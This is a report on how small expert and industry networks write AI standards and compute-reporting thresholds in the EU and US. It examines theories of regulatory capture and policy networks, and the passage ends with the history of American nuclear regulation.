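# How small expert and industry networks shape AI standards and compute-reporting rules

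## AI standards, compute thresholds and who writes them

Laws on artificial intelligence tend to state duties in general terms and leave the technical details to other documents. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools or police software, to run a quality management system. The details are in a separate document, EN 18286, which a committee of experts drafted and the European Commission accepted in October 2026. Other laws tie duties to an amount of computing power, so someone has to choose the amount and decide how companies should count it. Still others require tests of a model, and someone has to decide which tests are sufficient. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) calls this work operationalisation, meaning the translation of legal requirements and policy aims into concrete procedures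 or standards.

Fairly few people write AI standards and compute thresholds. They sit on standards committees, staff a handful of agency units, advise from a small number of research institutes, or work for the companies that train the most capable models. This report examines who they are, how they settle the details, and whether it matters that they are few. It might matter little, since the material is hard and a small group can finish a text that a large one would argue over for years. But some of the people who know most about training large models work for companies that the rules will bind, and a choice in a technical annex attracts less notice than a vote in parliament, so the small number may matter a good deal. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry's influence makes a rule or its enforcement serve that industry against the public interest. Judging whether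 that has happened in AI requires knowing how the rules are made and what legal force they have.

### Three kinds of rule

A technical standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as managing risk, keeping logs or checking a data set for bias. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, draft the standards. They set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Internationally, AI standards are drafted by SC 42, a subcommittee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Standards are voluntary, but a European one gains legal weight if the European Commission requested it and later cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. It is then a harmonised standard, and anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers, an effect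 known as the presumption of conformity.

Compute-reporting rules require companies to tell a government about large training runs, the resulting models or large computing clusters. In the EU, legislators wrote the threshold into the AI Act. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission, whose AI Office supervises such models and handles the notification. In the United States, President Biden set a threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), companies above it had to notify the government of their training plans, report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part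 of the Commerce Department best known for export controls, had to turn the order into a standing regulation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

Evaluation rules determine which tests a developer must run on a model, how it must run them and who checks the results. Frontier developers still control much of this. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models that are among the most capable available. They design many of the tests and write the internal policies on what happens after a bad result. Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, also test models, usually by agreement with the developer. The American government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency without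 regulatory powers. Developers give CAISI access voluntarily.

The EU has put more of this into law. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. It refers providers to a code of practice for how to do this. Independent experts drafted the code in a process organised by the AI Office, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. A company can rely on the code to show that it complies, but the code does not carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard on the same duties would. The text of the Act in SpringLex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* extends that presumption to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. Two outside groups advise on the Act, a Scientific Panel of independent experts and an Advisory Forum. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act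 Newsletter #115*, reports that the forum chose two co-chairs in November 2026, one from a civil-society organisation and one from an AI company.

### How a European harmonised standard comes about

EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to go the whole way, so its dates can serve as the example.

The Commission opens the procedure with a formal request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover and sets a deadline. It made its AI request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and asked for delivery by April 2025. In 2025 it replaced the request with one that matched the finished law and moved the deadline to August 2026, according to slides from the JTC 21 secretariat in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

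The committee then writes a draft. The experts on JTC 21 come from more than 20 countries and from large and small businesses, universities, consumer groups and other non-governmental organisations. National standards bodies appoint them, generally through mirror committees, which also form each country's position. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21. It said they could explain the law and comment on drafts, but had no vote and wrote none of the text. CEN and CENELEC withhold working documents from outsiders. When participants pass on information that is not in the official minutes, the organisations' code of conduct forbids them to disclose one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Critics object to the secrecy and question whether the committee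 is balanced. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 and in November 2026 asked the Commission for more transparency in the drafting, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

Because drafting was running late, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that JTC 21 would, as an exceptional measure, form a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups for final comments.

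A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies publish it and collect comments from anyone who wishes to send them. CEN's catalogue entry *prEN 18286* gives 30 October 2025 as the start of this stage for EN 18286. After the committee has dealt with the comments, the national bodies, not individual experts, vote formally on the final text. CEN's later catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists 11 June 2026 as the closing date for the vote on EN 18286. Under the emergency measures of October 2025, if the enquiry on one of the affected standards is positive, CEN-CENELEC can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. A text could therefore go forward for citation with some objections unanswered.

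CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July 2026, but publication alone has no effect under the Act, because the Commission must first assess the text. Officials of the AI Office, with help from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compare it with the law and the request. They use a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed for outside consultants. Among other things, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. The Commission tried the method in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found faults in the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

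This assessment can rule a text out. The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organisation, for the quality-management duty in Article 17 of the Act, although many companies already used it and accepting it would have been convenient. It refused because the ISO text and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what a management system is for. But the Commission holds that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical substance as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. If a standard fails the assessment, the Commission can instead issue its own "common specifications" under Article 41, though it was not planning to when it answered the Ombudsman.

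Citation in the Official Journal completes the procedure. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that EN 18286 was cited through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and according to Digital Policy Alert the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026. A provider who follows it is now presumed to comply with Article 17, but not with the Act's other requirements. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the duty to comply with Article 17 starts in December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

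The presumption mainly changes who has to prove what. If a provider follows the standard, it is presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A provider may ignore the standard, but then it must work out for itself what Article 17 requires and persuade an authority that it has done enough. Most companies will probably follow the standard because it is safer, so a voluntary document comes to govern much of what they do. The EU's Court of Justice drew a similar conclusion in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), where it treated cited harmonised standards as part of EU law. In 2024 it added that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. The European Commission interprets the 2024 judgment as covering only the cited text, not drafts or minutes.

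After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can still lodge a formal objection, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer deadlines, new transparency duties and wider participation in standard-setting to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree.

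### Agency rules and voluntary standards in the United States

An American agency that wants to bind companies writes the rule itself, normally through notice-and-comment rulemaking. This process, set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, requires the agency to publish a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, cite the statute that authorizes it, and invite written comments from anyone. The agency must consider the comments, answer the significant ones and explain its final text. A court can strike the rule down if the reasoning is inadequate or if the agency has exceeded its powers.

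Officials write the rule themselves and outsiders comment on a draft, whereas on JTC 21 outside experts write the standard and officials decide at the end whether to accept it. Comments on a draft rule usually go into a public docket, where a reader can see which company asked for what. There is no such public record for a JTC 21 working group. The docket can still be incomplete, because an agency may talk to companies for months before it publishes anything and may have settled most of the design by then.

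NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 after workshops and several rounds of public comment. Companies may adopt it, adapt it or ignore it, and no federal law attaches a general presumption of conformity to it. The framework gains legal force when others refer to it, for instance in a customer's contract or a state statute. The same is true of SC 42's standards. American experts take part in SC 42 through the American National Standards Institute, the US member of ISO.

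### Training compute and why regulators count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a measure of a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

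For the language models in common use, a short formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. To process one token, the model carries out roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and then only that part enters the formula.)

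Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 24 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (24 × 10^12), or about 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model would take 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below it. The larger run would occupy about 53,000 A100 processors for a week at full speed, which no real training run sustains.

The formula covers the main training run, known as pre-training. Developers then refine the model in further rounds, and whether to count these is the kind of detail that a small group ends up deciding. A recital in the AI Act suggests that everything before deployment should count, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model many times. Their figures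 are from 2024. Developers have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning after pre-training, so the choice now makes a larger difference to the total. There was also no standard method of counting when Heim and Koessler wrote, and they recommended guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers.

Regulators want to know early which models could do serious harm. Capability can't be tested until there is a model to test, but a developer can estimate training compute from its plans before the run begins. The estimate is informative because of scaling laws, the pattern across many experiments in which models trained with more compute have made smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors have tended to go with greater capability. Training compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning the developer's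 secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small firms.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds a physical argument. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, and only a few companies can design and make those chips. Governments can therefore find the hardware, measure its use and, if necessary, deny access to it. A small circle of people developed this case. Lennart Heim is an author of both papers, and five of the second paper's 19 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation.

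Compute is a crude measure of danger. A specialised model trained with little compute can be hazardous, while a very large model may be harmless. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of capability, and refinements after training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that any threshold may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism but still see a use for compute thresholds as a first filter. Under their approach, crossing the threshold brings a model to the regulator's attention and obliges the developer to test it, and the safeguards required depend on the test results. The filter still has to be set at a particular level while training compute keeps growing, by about fourfold a year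 on Heim and Koessler's estimate. At that rate, training compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, which equals the gap between the European and American thresholds.

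## What counts as capture

Suppose a government proposes a reporting threshold of 10^25 operations, large developers object, and the final rule sets it at 10^26, so fewer companies have to report. The developers may have pushed officials into serving the industry's interests over the public's. Or they may have convinced officials, correctly, that the lower threshold would give a small office more reports about harmless models than it could handle. Both explanations fit the facts, but only the first describes capture. Scholars have proposed several ways to tell such cases apart, and they disagree about both what capture is and how to prove it.

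### Theories of capture

The modern theory begins with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can compel people to act or to pay, and an industry can use that power to obtain a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products (butter producers, he wrote, wish to suppress margarine) or have officials enforce a fixed price. He expected an industry to prefer control of entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. He used this to explain why American oil refiners had import quotas instead of direct payments.

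An industry can win political favours even though it has far fewer votes than the public that pays for them. Stigler argued that this happens because a quota costs each consumer too little to be worth investigating, while the companies have a great deal at stake and can repay a political party with money and votes. He took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a compact group organises more easily than a scattered one (ProMarket, 2021).

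Stigler tested the theory on American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads lost business to trucks mainly on short hauls, so he expected stricter limits where the average rail haul was short. He expected looser limits where many farms had trucks or the roads were good. Data from 48 states fitted all three expectations, and for four-wheel trucks the three factors accounted for about half of the variation. The fit was much weaker for six-wheel trucks, and he conceded that the results of a similar test on occupational licensing were "not robust".

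Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. This reasoning is weak because almost any rule leaves some people better off. As the economist Roger Noll objected, anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote Noll's objection and complain that a generation of economists copied Stigler's shortcut.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, amended the theory in 1976. In his model, a regulator chooses a price p to win as much political support M as possible. Support falls as consumers pay more and rises with the industry's profit π. At the price that maximises support, the support lost by a further small increase equals the support gained from the extra profit:

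−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

The left side is positive, so profit must still be rising at that price. The regulator therefore sets a price below the one the industry would choose. By the same logic, a regulator who wants support from both developers and worried voters would set a compute threshold between the levels the two groups prefer.

Peltzman later gave a less absolute version of Stigler's thesis, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He pointed out that a rule can improve safety on balance and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can far more easily afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective than small ones can, and many smaller banks left the market after the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010.

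Stigler mostly described industries that want regulation. Companies can also use their influence to make a rule, or its enforcement, weaker than the legislature intended or than would best serve the public interest. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they think most of the recent complaints about capture are of this kind.

Capture has many definitions, so a writer who alleges it has to say which one they mean. In a 2006 literature review, Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a narrow sense, in which a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that oversees it, from a broad sense, in which special interests influence state intervention of any kind. He also found little evidence on the causes and consequences of capture. In the *Conclusion* to the 2014 volume, Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly correct, though becoming less so.

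### A test in two parts

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture by two conditions. A policy outcome must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry influence on policymakers, exerted through particular mechanisms. The outcome can involve the content of a rule, its enforcement, or the design of institutions, as when an agency has too little money to act. The definition covers both rules that are too weak and rules that are too strict.

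To establish the first condition, a critic has to commit to an account of the public interest. This is awkward in AI policy because the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation. Carpenter and Moss ask for a "defeasible" account, meaning one that others could show to be wrong, but they do not choose between accounts. A critic could say, for example, that the threshold should catch every model that can give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, without requiring reports from university laboratories. This account is defeasible because others can look for dangerous models that the rule misses and laboratories that it burdens, whereas "the threshold should serve the public" gives them nothing specific to check.

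The second condition requires evidence of how the influence worked. Sometimes this is easy to see, as when a company submits a paragraph that then appears in the rule, or an official who wrote an exemption takes a job with a company that benefits from it. Two mechanisms are harder to see. The legal scholar James Kwak described cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's worldview and come to believe that they serve the public by doing what the industry wants. Wei and colleagues summarise Kwak as saying that officials may be more receptive to people they see as part of their own group, people in their social networks or people of higher status.

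Such sympathy alone does not prove capture. An official may trust the estimates of former colleagues at a developer simply because they were good engineers. Carpenter and Moss would count a shift in officials' thinking as capture only if companies deliberately caused it for private gain and it harmed the public. Wei and colleagues also include companies that take advantage of social ties they did not create, but their view still requires evidence that the company did something.

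The other mechanism is information overload, for which Wei and colleagues cite the administrative law scholar Wendy Wagner. Companies send a regulator more material than its staff can assess, so each claim gets less scrutiny. Notice-and-comment rulemaking is vulnerable to this tactic because the agency cannot safely ignore a significant comment. A large company can probably add a thousand pages to a docket for less than it costs a small office to check them. A long docket may also just mean that many people commented, so evidence of capture would have to show that the volume kept staff from examining a claim that mattered.

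Even when the mechanism of influence is well documented, it can remain unclear what officials would have adopted if the industry had not used its influence. This question is easy to overlook. In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the range of frequencies for broadcasting, and later writers blamed the existing stations, which stood to gain from the shortage. According to Moss and Carpenter, Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found no evidence that broadcasters had tried to influence the decision improperly. They also found that listeners and manufacturers had supported the refusal because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. The commission would very likely have made the same decision without any pressure from the stations.

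Nobody can observe the rule that would have existed without industry influence, but some comparisons help. Researchers can compare an early draft with a later one and check what companies submitted in between, though earlier talks with companies may already have shaped the first draft. They can also compare countries where industry had a larger or smaller role, though this works badly if one country copied its compute threshold from another.

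Whether industry influence counts as capture also depends heavily on what one assumes would have happened without it. If company experts on JTC 21 wrote most of a standard, the committee might otherwise have produced the same text a year later, a stricter text that nobody could apply, or no text at all. The public probably gained from the companies' work compared with having no standard, but it may have lost compared with having one written by equally skilled experts on public salaries. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore name the alternative and show that it was achievable.

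Carpenter and Moss set a stricter standard than the two-part test. They want an account of the public interest that is open to rebuttal, proof that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and proof that the industry sought the shift and took action that plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct American airline regulator, is perhaps the best candidate they know of, but even it does not clearly pass because proof of the industry's part remains elusive. They accept that their standard may miss real cases but consider false accusations the more common problem.

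A standard for capture that requires proof of intent suits a process that leaves a public record, as American rulemaking does. JTC 21 leaves no record that outsiders can see, so they could seldom prove intent even if it existed. Failure to prove capture there is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

### Four constructed cases

Suppose an association of frontier developers writes a method for counting training compute, and an agency adopts it word for word. Independent engineers examine the method and find it accurate, easy to apply and hard to cheat. The industry's influence was almost total, but this is not capture, because the public got a good rule. It would be capture if the method left out, say, the compute developers use for reinforcement learning, and dangerous models fell below the reporting threshold as a result.

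Officials can also get a rule wrong on their own. Suppose they work from outdated figures and set a threshold so high that it misses models it should cover. Developers save money, but this is not capture either, because none of them asked for the threshold, supplied the figures or otherwise caused the mistake. If developers later notice the error and successfully lobby to keep it, the decision to keep it may be capture.

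Capture is less obvious when a foundation pays for a network of experts, the experts write a strict reporting rule, and the companies that must follow it dislike it. Critics have alleged something similar about the American compute-reporting rule. Such a case is not regulatory capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, because the influence did not come from industry. Carpenter and Moss allow "industry" to be replaced with "interest" in their definition, since activists may value a good such as safety more than the public does. In that wider sense the network could have captured the rule, but only if the rule harmed the public interest, and the companies' dislike of the rule does not show whether it did.

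Some critics doubt that such experts and the industry are on opposite sides. The R Street Institute, a think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists." The name comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the bans increased their own sales. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that philanthropic and government interest in existential risk ended up strengthening the government's ties with technology companies. Either claim would matter if some developers privately wanted the rule, or if the foundation's donors owned shares in a company that gained from it. But this case assumes that no company wants the rule, so no company fills the bootleggers' role.

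Finally, suppose that several large developers persuade a government to require an expensive safety test that smaller rivals cannot afford. Most people in AI policy have this case in mind when they speak of capture. The industry clearly influenced the rule, so whether this is capture depends on whether the rule goes against the public interest. If the test prevents serious harm and no cheaper one would do, the rule is worthwhile even though it reduces competition. If a cheaper test would protect people equally well, and the large developers argued against it to keep rivals out, the case counts as capture. The burden on small firms is not enough to show capture because, as Peltzman observed, useful safety rules often burden them too.

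A captured rule may still be better than none. Moss and Carpenter express this as an inequality. Let B be the benefits of a rule, K its ordinary costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that would make a rule worth having. Capture is strong when

B − K − C < η

and weak when the rule stays above that level. Say that the safety test prevents harm worth $100 million a year and costs $40 million to run, and that η is zero. If the features that the large developers added cost the public another $30 million, the rule still yields $30 million and the capture is weak. If those features cost $75 million, the public loses $15 million a year and would be better off without the rule. The authors suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. In cases of weak capture, repealing the rule would throw away a benefit, and it makes more sense to remove the features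 that companies obtained for themselves.

### Does heavy industry participation show capture?

Critics of standards committees and advisory groups often point to the number of company employees who take part. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. People from the regulated companies hold many of the seats or supply much of the text.
2. People who write a rule influence its content.
3. Companies want rules that cost them little or that hurt their rivals.
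4. What companies want differs from what is good for the public.
5. Therefore the rule serves the companies at the public's expense.

The first premise can be checked by counting. The second is usually true, though participants may cancel one another out, since a chip maker, a hospital supplier and a frontier developer want different standards. The third is a fair assumption about companies in general but may be false of a particular clause, since companies also want clear rules and customers who trust their products. The fourth is the hardest to establish, because interests diverge on some points and coincide on others, and the argument requires them to diverge on the point that the rule decided. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) observes that researchers have often found that agencies' decisions match an industry's wishes, but few have shown that the match reflects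 capture rather than ordinary representation or a coincidence of interests.

Seat counts can establish insider influence, meaning influence held by people who regularly take part in making a rule. They also show that companies had an opportunity to capture the rule, which is a reason to examine its text closely. Concluding that capture occurred still requires finding something wrong with the rule.

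Defenders of industry participation reply that regulators need technical knowledge to write technical rules, and that companies hold much of it. A regulator cannot write a sensible method for counting compute without knowing how developers train models today. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and even desirable for this reason. The political scientist Nolan McCarty goes further in a chapter that Moss and Carpenter summarise. He argues that decisions in complex fields may appear to favour an industry even when regulators are pursuing the public interest, because regulators need the industry's information. The result may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

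But officials' need for information also gives companies power. A company can choose which results to share and which to describe as too sensitive, and officials who have never trained a large model may not know what to ask for. Even honest officials can end up writing the rule the company wanted. Bringing in academics only partly solves the problem, because they may also depend on companies for money, data or computing power. The economist Luigi Zingales argues in the 2014 volume that if special interests influence economists, regulators who rely on those economists can end up serving the same interests.

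Companies can supply knowledge that a rule needs and use it to steer the rule, sometimes in the same meeting. How worrying this is depends on whether officials can check what companies tell them. Moss and Carpenter note that American pharmaceutical regulation partly avoids McCarty's problem because it generates information by requiring a drug company to submit evidence about its product before selling it. A government is in a similar position if it can demand test results from AI developers and has staff who can repeat the tests. If it has to take a developer's word, industry participation is more worrying, and capture is also harder to prove because the developer holds the documents that would show what it withheld.

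### Narrow and broad uses of the word

Writers on AI seldom apply a test as demanding as these, and some follow Stigler closely. Metcalf (2025), in an *AI & Society* article summarised by the Longterm Wiki, argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage, and describes the harms and injustices that could follow. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, likewise expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He prefers general law, such as liability for harm, to new statutes for each technology.

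Metcalf's warning deserves to be taken seriously because safety tests can cost a small company almost as much as a large one, incumbents know most about how to run them, and few politicians want to be seen opposing safety. These conditions make safety rules vulnerable to capture but don't show that it has happened, and some rules apply only to the largest models, which burdens incumbents and spares most of their rivals. If Metcalf's usage treated every advantage to an incumbent as exploitation, it would over-count, because a sound safety rule may happen to favour large firms. A definition built around incumbents who exploit safety rules would also miss corrosive capture, in which companies prevent a rule or strip it of substance. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes something closer to corrosive capture, arguing that companies' own evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques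 also serve as instruments of legal influence against oversight.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, use the term much more broadly, for cases in which powerful industries influence, manipulate or undermine the authorities that oversee them. Their list of 27 mechanisms includes shaping public debate and evading existing laws. Their definition covers the weak, delayed and abandoned rules that Metcalf's emphasis leaves out, but also conduct that would fail the two-part test. A company that breaks copyright law has not, by doing so, changed a rule or persuaded anyone to stop enforcing one. An executive who claims that regulation stifles innovation may be trying to mislead officials, or may be right about a particular bill.

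Birhane and colleagues looked for their mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. They state that the study does not measure how far capture occurs, so the figure is not a count of captured rules. They collected articles published around the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and three international AI summits, and 75 of the articles came from Reuters. This method could also miss a good deal, because journalists cover summits and lobbying campaigns but rarely hear about a definition that a dozen specialists change in a working draft.

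## Closed policy networks and loose ones

Whether a policy network is closed depends on who takes part, how long they stay and whether they can keep other people out. When a dozen specialists settle a definition in a working draft, few outsiders know about it and fewer can object. Judging whether the resulting rule is captured requires knowing whose interests it serves and how it came to serve them, though critics sometimes treat the closed process as capture in itself.

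A closed network may serve the public. Texas Politics, a University of Texas teaching site, says tight alliances of officials and interest groups may improve efficiency and expertise, but it also warns of backroom deals and favours to special interests. An open process may still be captured, even when anyone can comment, as with a draft American rule. If only the largest developers can pay engineers to write detailed comments, officials may base the rule on what those companies sent. Closure is still worth studying because outsiders can't correct a draft they never see, and because closure is much easier to observe than capture.

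### Five descriptions of a network

American political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s, and journalists such as Douglass Cater in *Power in Washington* (1964), described small "subgovernments" that ran particular programmes. Later writers called them iron triangles. Each consists of a government agency, the congressional committee that oversees it and the interest groups that benefit from its work. The committee passes favourable laws, the agency carries them out in return for a bigger budget, and the groups help the committee's members win re-election. These arrangements usually outlast presidents who try to interfere with them.

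Heclo (1978), in *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment*, called this picture "not so much wrong as it is disastrously incomplete". In newer areas of policy he saw what he called issue networks, in which many people move in and out of a debate that nobody controls. Their members know the subject and one another, but they often disagree, and many care more about being right than about money. His example was President Carter's energy plan. Experts close to the conservation movement drafted it, and economists who had been left out won last-minute changes. Then tax reformers, nuclear specialists and civil rights groups interested in jobs joined the argument in Congress, and no one could unite them all in a coalition.

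Heclo did not think that looser networks made government more democratic. Few ordinary citizens join them. The experts in them gain standing by finding complications and challenging accepted views, so their debates seldom end. The public keeps hearing expert claims and counterclaims and may stop believing any of them.

In *Policy Networks in British Government* (1992), David Marsh and R. A. W. Rhodes put networks on a scale from issue networks to policy communities. A policy community has very few members, who deliberately exclude some groups. They meet often, share basic values and accept the outcomes, and each has something the others need. According to Marsh and Rhodes's table, reprinted in Dowding's *Model or Metaphor?* (1995), one group may dominate a policy community, but the community lasts only if every member gains something. In an issue network, one participant's gain tends to be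 another's loss, and people with more resources and better access have more power, so an open network can be very unequal.

The concept of an epistemic community concerns experts in particular. Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share four things:

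- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would help
- standards for judging whether a claim is true
- a common policy project, which they presumably pursue because they think it will improve people's lives

Such experts gain influence when officials face a problem they don't understand. The officials ask for advice, come to see the problem as the experts do, and may hand over some of the work. The influence lasts if members of the community take positions in government. Haas and his co-authors used the idea to explain international agreements on matters such as the ozone layer and nuclear arms control. Two decades later, Cross (2013) found in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that the concept had developed little and that most studies had confined it to groups of scientists.

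Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied how closed policy arrangements begin and end. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they described policy monopolies, in which a small set of institutions controls a subject and the subject's favourable public image discourages others from interfering. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), their outline for the book, they argued that industries obtain these arrangements during waves of public enthusiasm, often with help from sympathetic officials. A monopoly may last for decades and then collapse quickly when the public image changes.

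A single group can fit several of these descriptions. An iron triangle is also a policy monopoly as long as the public approves of its work. An epistemic community may be one of many participants in an issue network, or its members may fill the key posts in a policy community. An epistemic community is distinctive because shared beliefs hold it together, whereas an iron triangle depends on exchange and could survive even if its members privately disagreed about everything else.

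Dowding doubted that these labels explain much. Calling a network closed, he argued, describes the situation without explaining why outsiders can't get in. To explain that, he would look at what each participant can bargain with, such as information, legal authority, reputation or the ability to reward and punish. In one of his examples, a local committee on the south-east coast of England wanted stronger sea walls than the ministry would pay for. The argument was highly technical, but both sides had their own engineers, so expertise seems to have mattered less than the ministry's control of the money.

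### Six tests

A researcher could turn these descriptions into questions and answer them from membership lists, meeting records and career histories. Most of the questions below come from Marsh and Rhodes's table, and the last extends their point about continuity.

| Test | Closed network | Loose network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | Few, and they leave some affected groups out | Many, with no clear boundary |
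| Turnover | The same people stay for years | People come and go as the issue changes |
| Shared assumptions | Members agree on the problem and accept the results | Members know the same facts but want different things |
| Control of access | Members decide who sees drafts or gets a hearing | Outsiders can reach decision-makers by other routes |
| Exchange of resources | Each member supplies something the others need | Many have little to offer, and officials merely consult them |
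| Change of government | Members and policy both stay in place | New leaders bring in other people or drop the policy |

Control of access is probably the most informative of the six. If members can refuse a qualified critic a seat or a copy of the draft, the network is closed in a sense that should concern the public. Small size and agreement don't show that anyone has been kept out, since a network may be small only because few people are interested, and its members may agree because the evidence is good.

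The last test needs care, because a determined government can still defeat a network that was closed for decades. Dowding cites British health policy, which doctors had long dominated. Margaret Thatcher's government reorganised the health service after a review by a small team of ministers who took very little outside advice. The secretary of state then told the service to work out the details and leave the framework alone. Doctors kept much of their control over clinical work but lost control of the larger decisions.

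### How American nuclear regulation opened up

American civil nuclear power met nearly all of these tests for about two decades. In 1946 Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and gave it exclusive jurisdiction over bills on civil and military nuclear power. The committee worked with the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1982), the committee dominated the whole programme from 1947 until the mid-1970s, and the public heard about many basic decisions only after insiders had made them in private.

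The participants all believed that the country needed atomic energy. The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* recounts that the government provided companies with technology, guaranteed contracts and subsidies. In return, the companies built the reactors that the committee and the commission wanted. The committee also gained a say in funding from 1951, when, according to Power Magazine, three of its members began sitting on the Senate's appropriations committee whenever atomic matters came up. The arrangement outlasted changes of party in the White House in 1953, 1961 and 1969.

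Even this network was not fully closed. The House of Representatives never gave the committee the same role in appropriations, and the two quarrelled about it. In the introduction to an official history of early nuclear regulation, Walker (1997) also names state governments, other federal agencies and scientific organisations among the groups that influenced policy.

Opposition grew in the late 1960s, as people objected to the hot water that reactors discharged into rivers and lakes. Scientists, including some at the commission's own laboratories, disputed its radiation limits and later questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work in an accident. The commission could no longer present its critics as ignorant of the technology.

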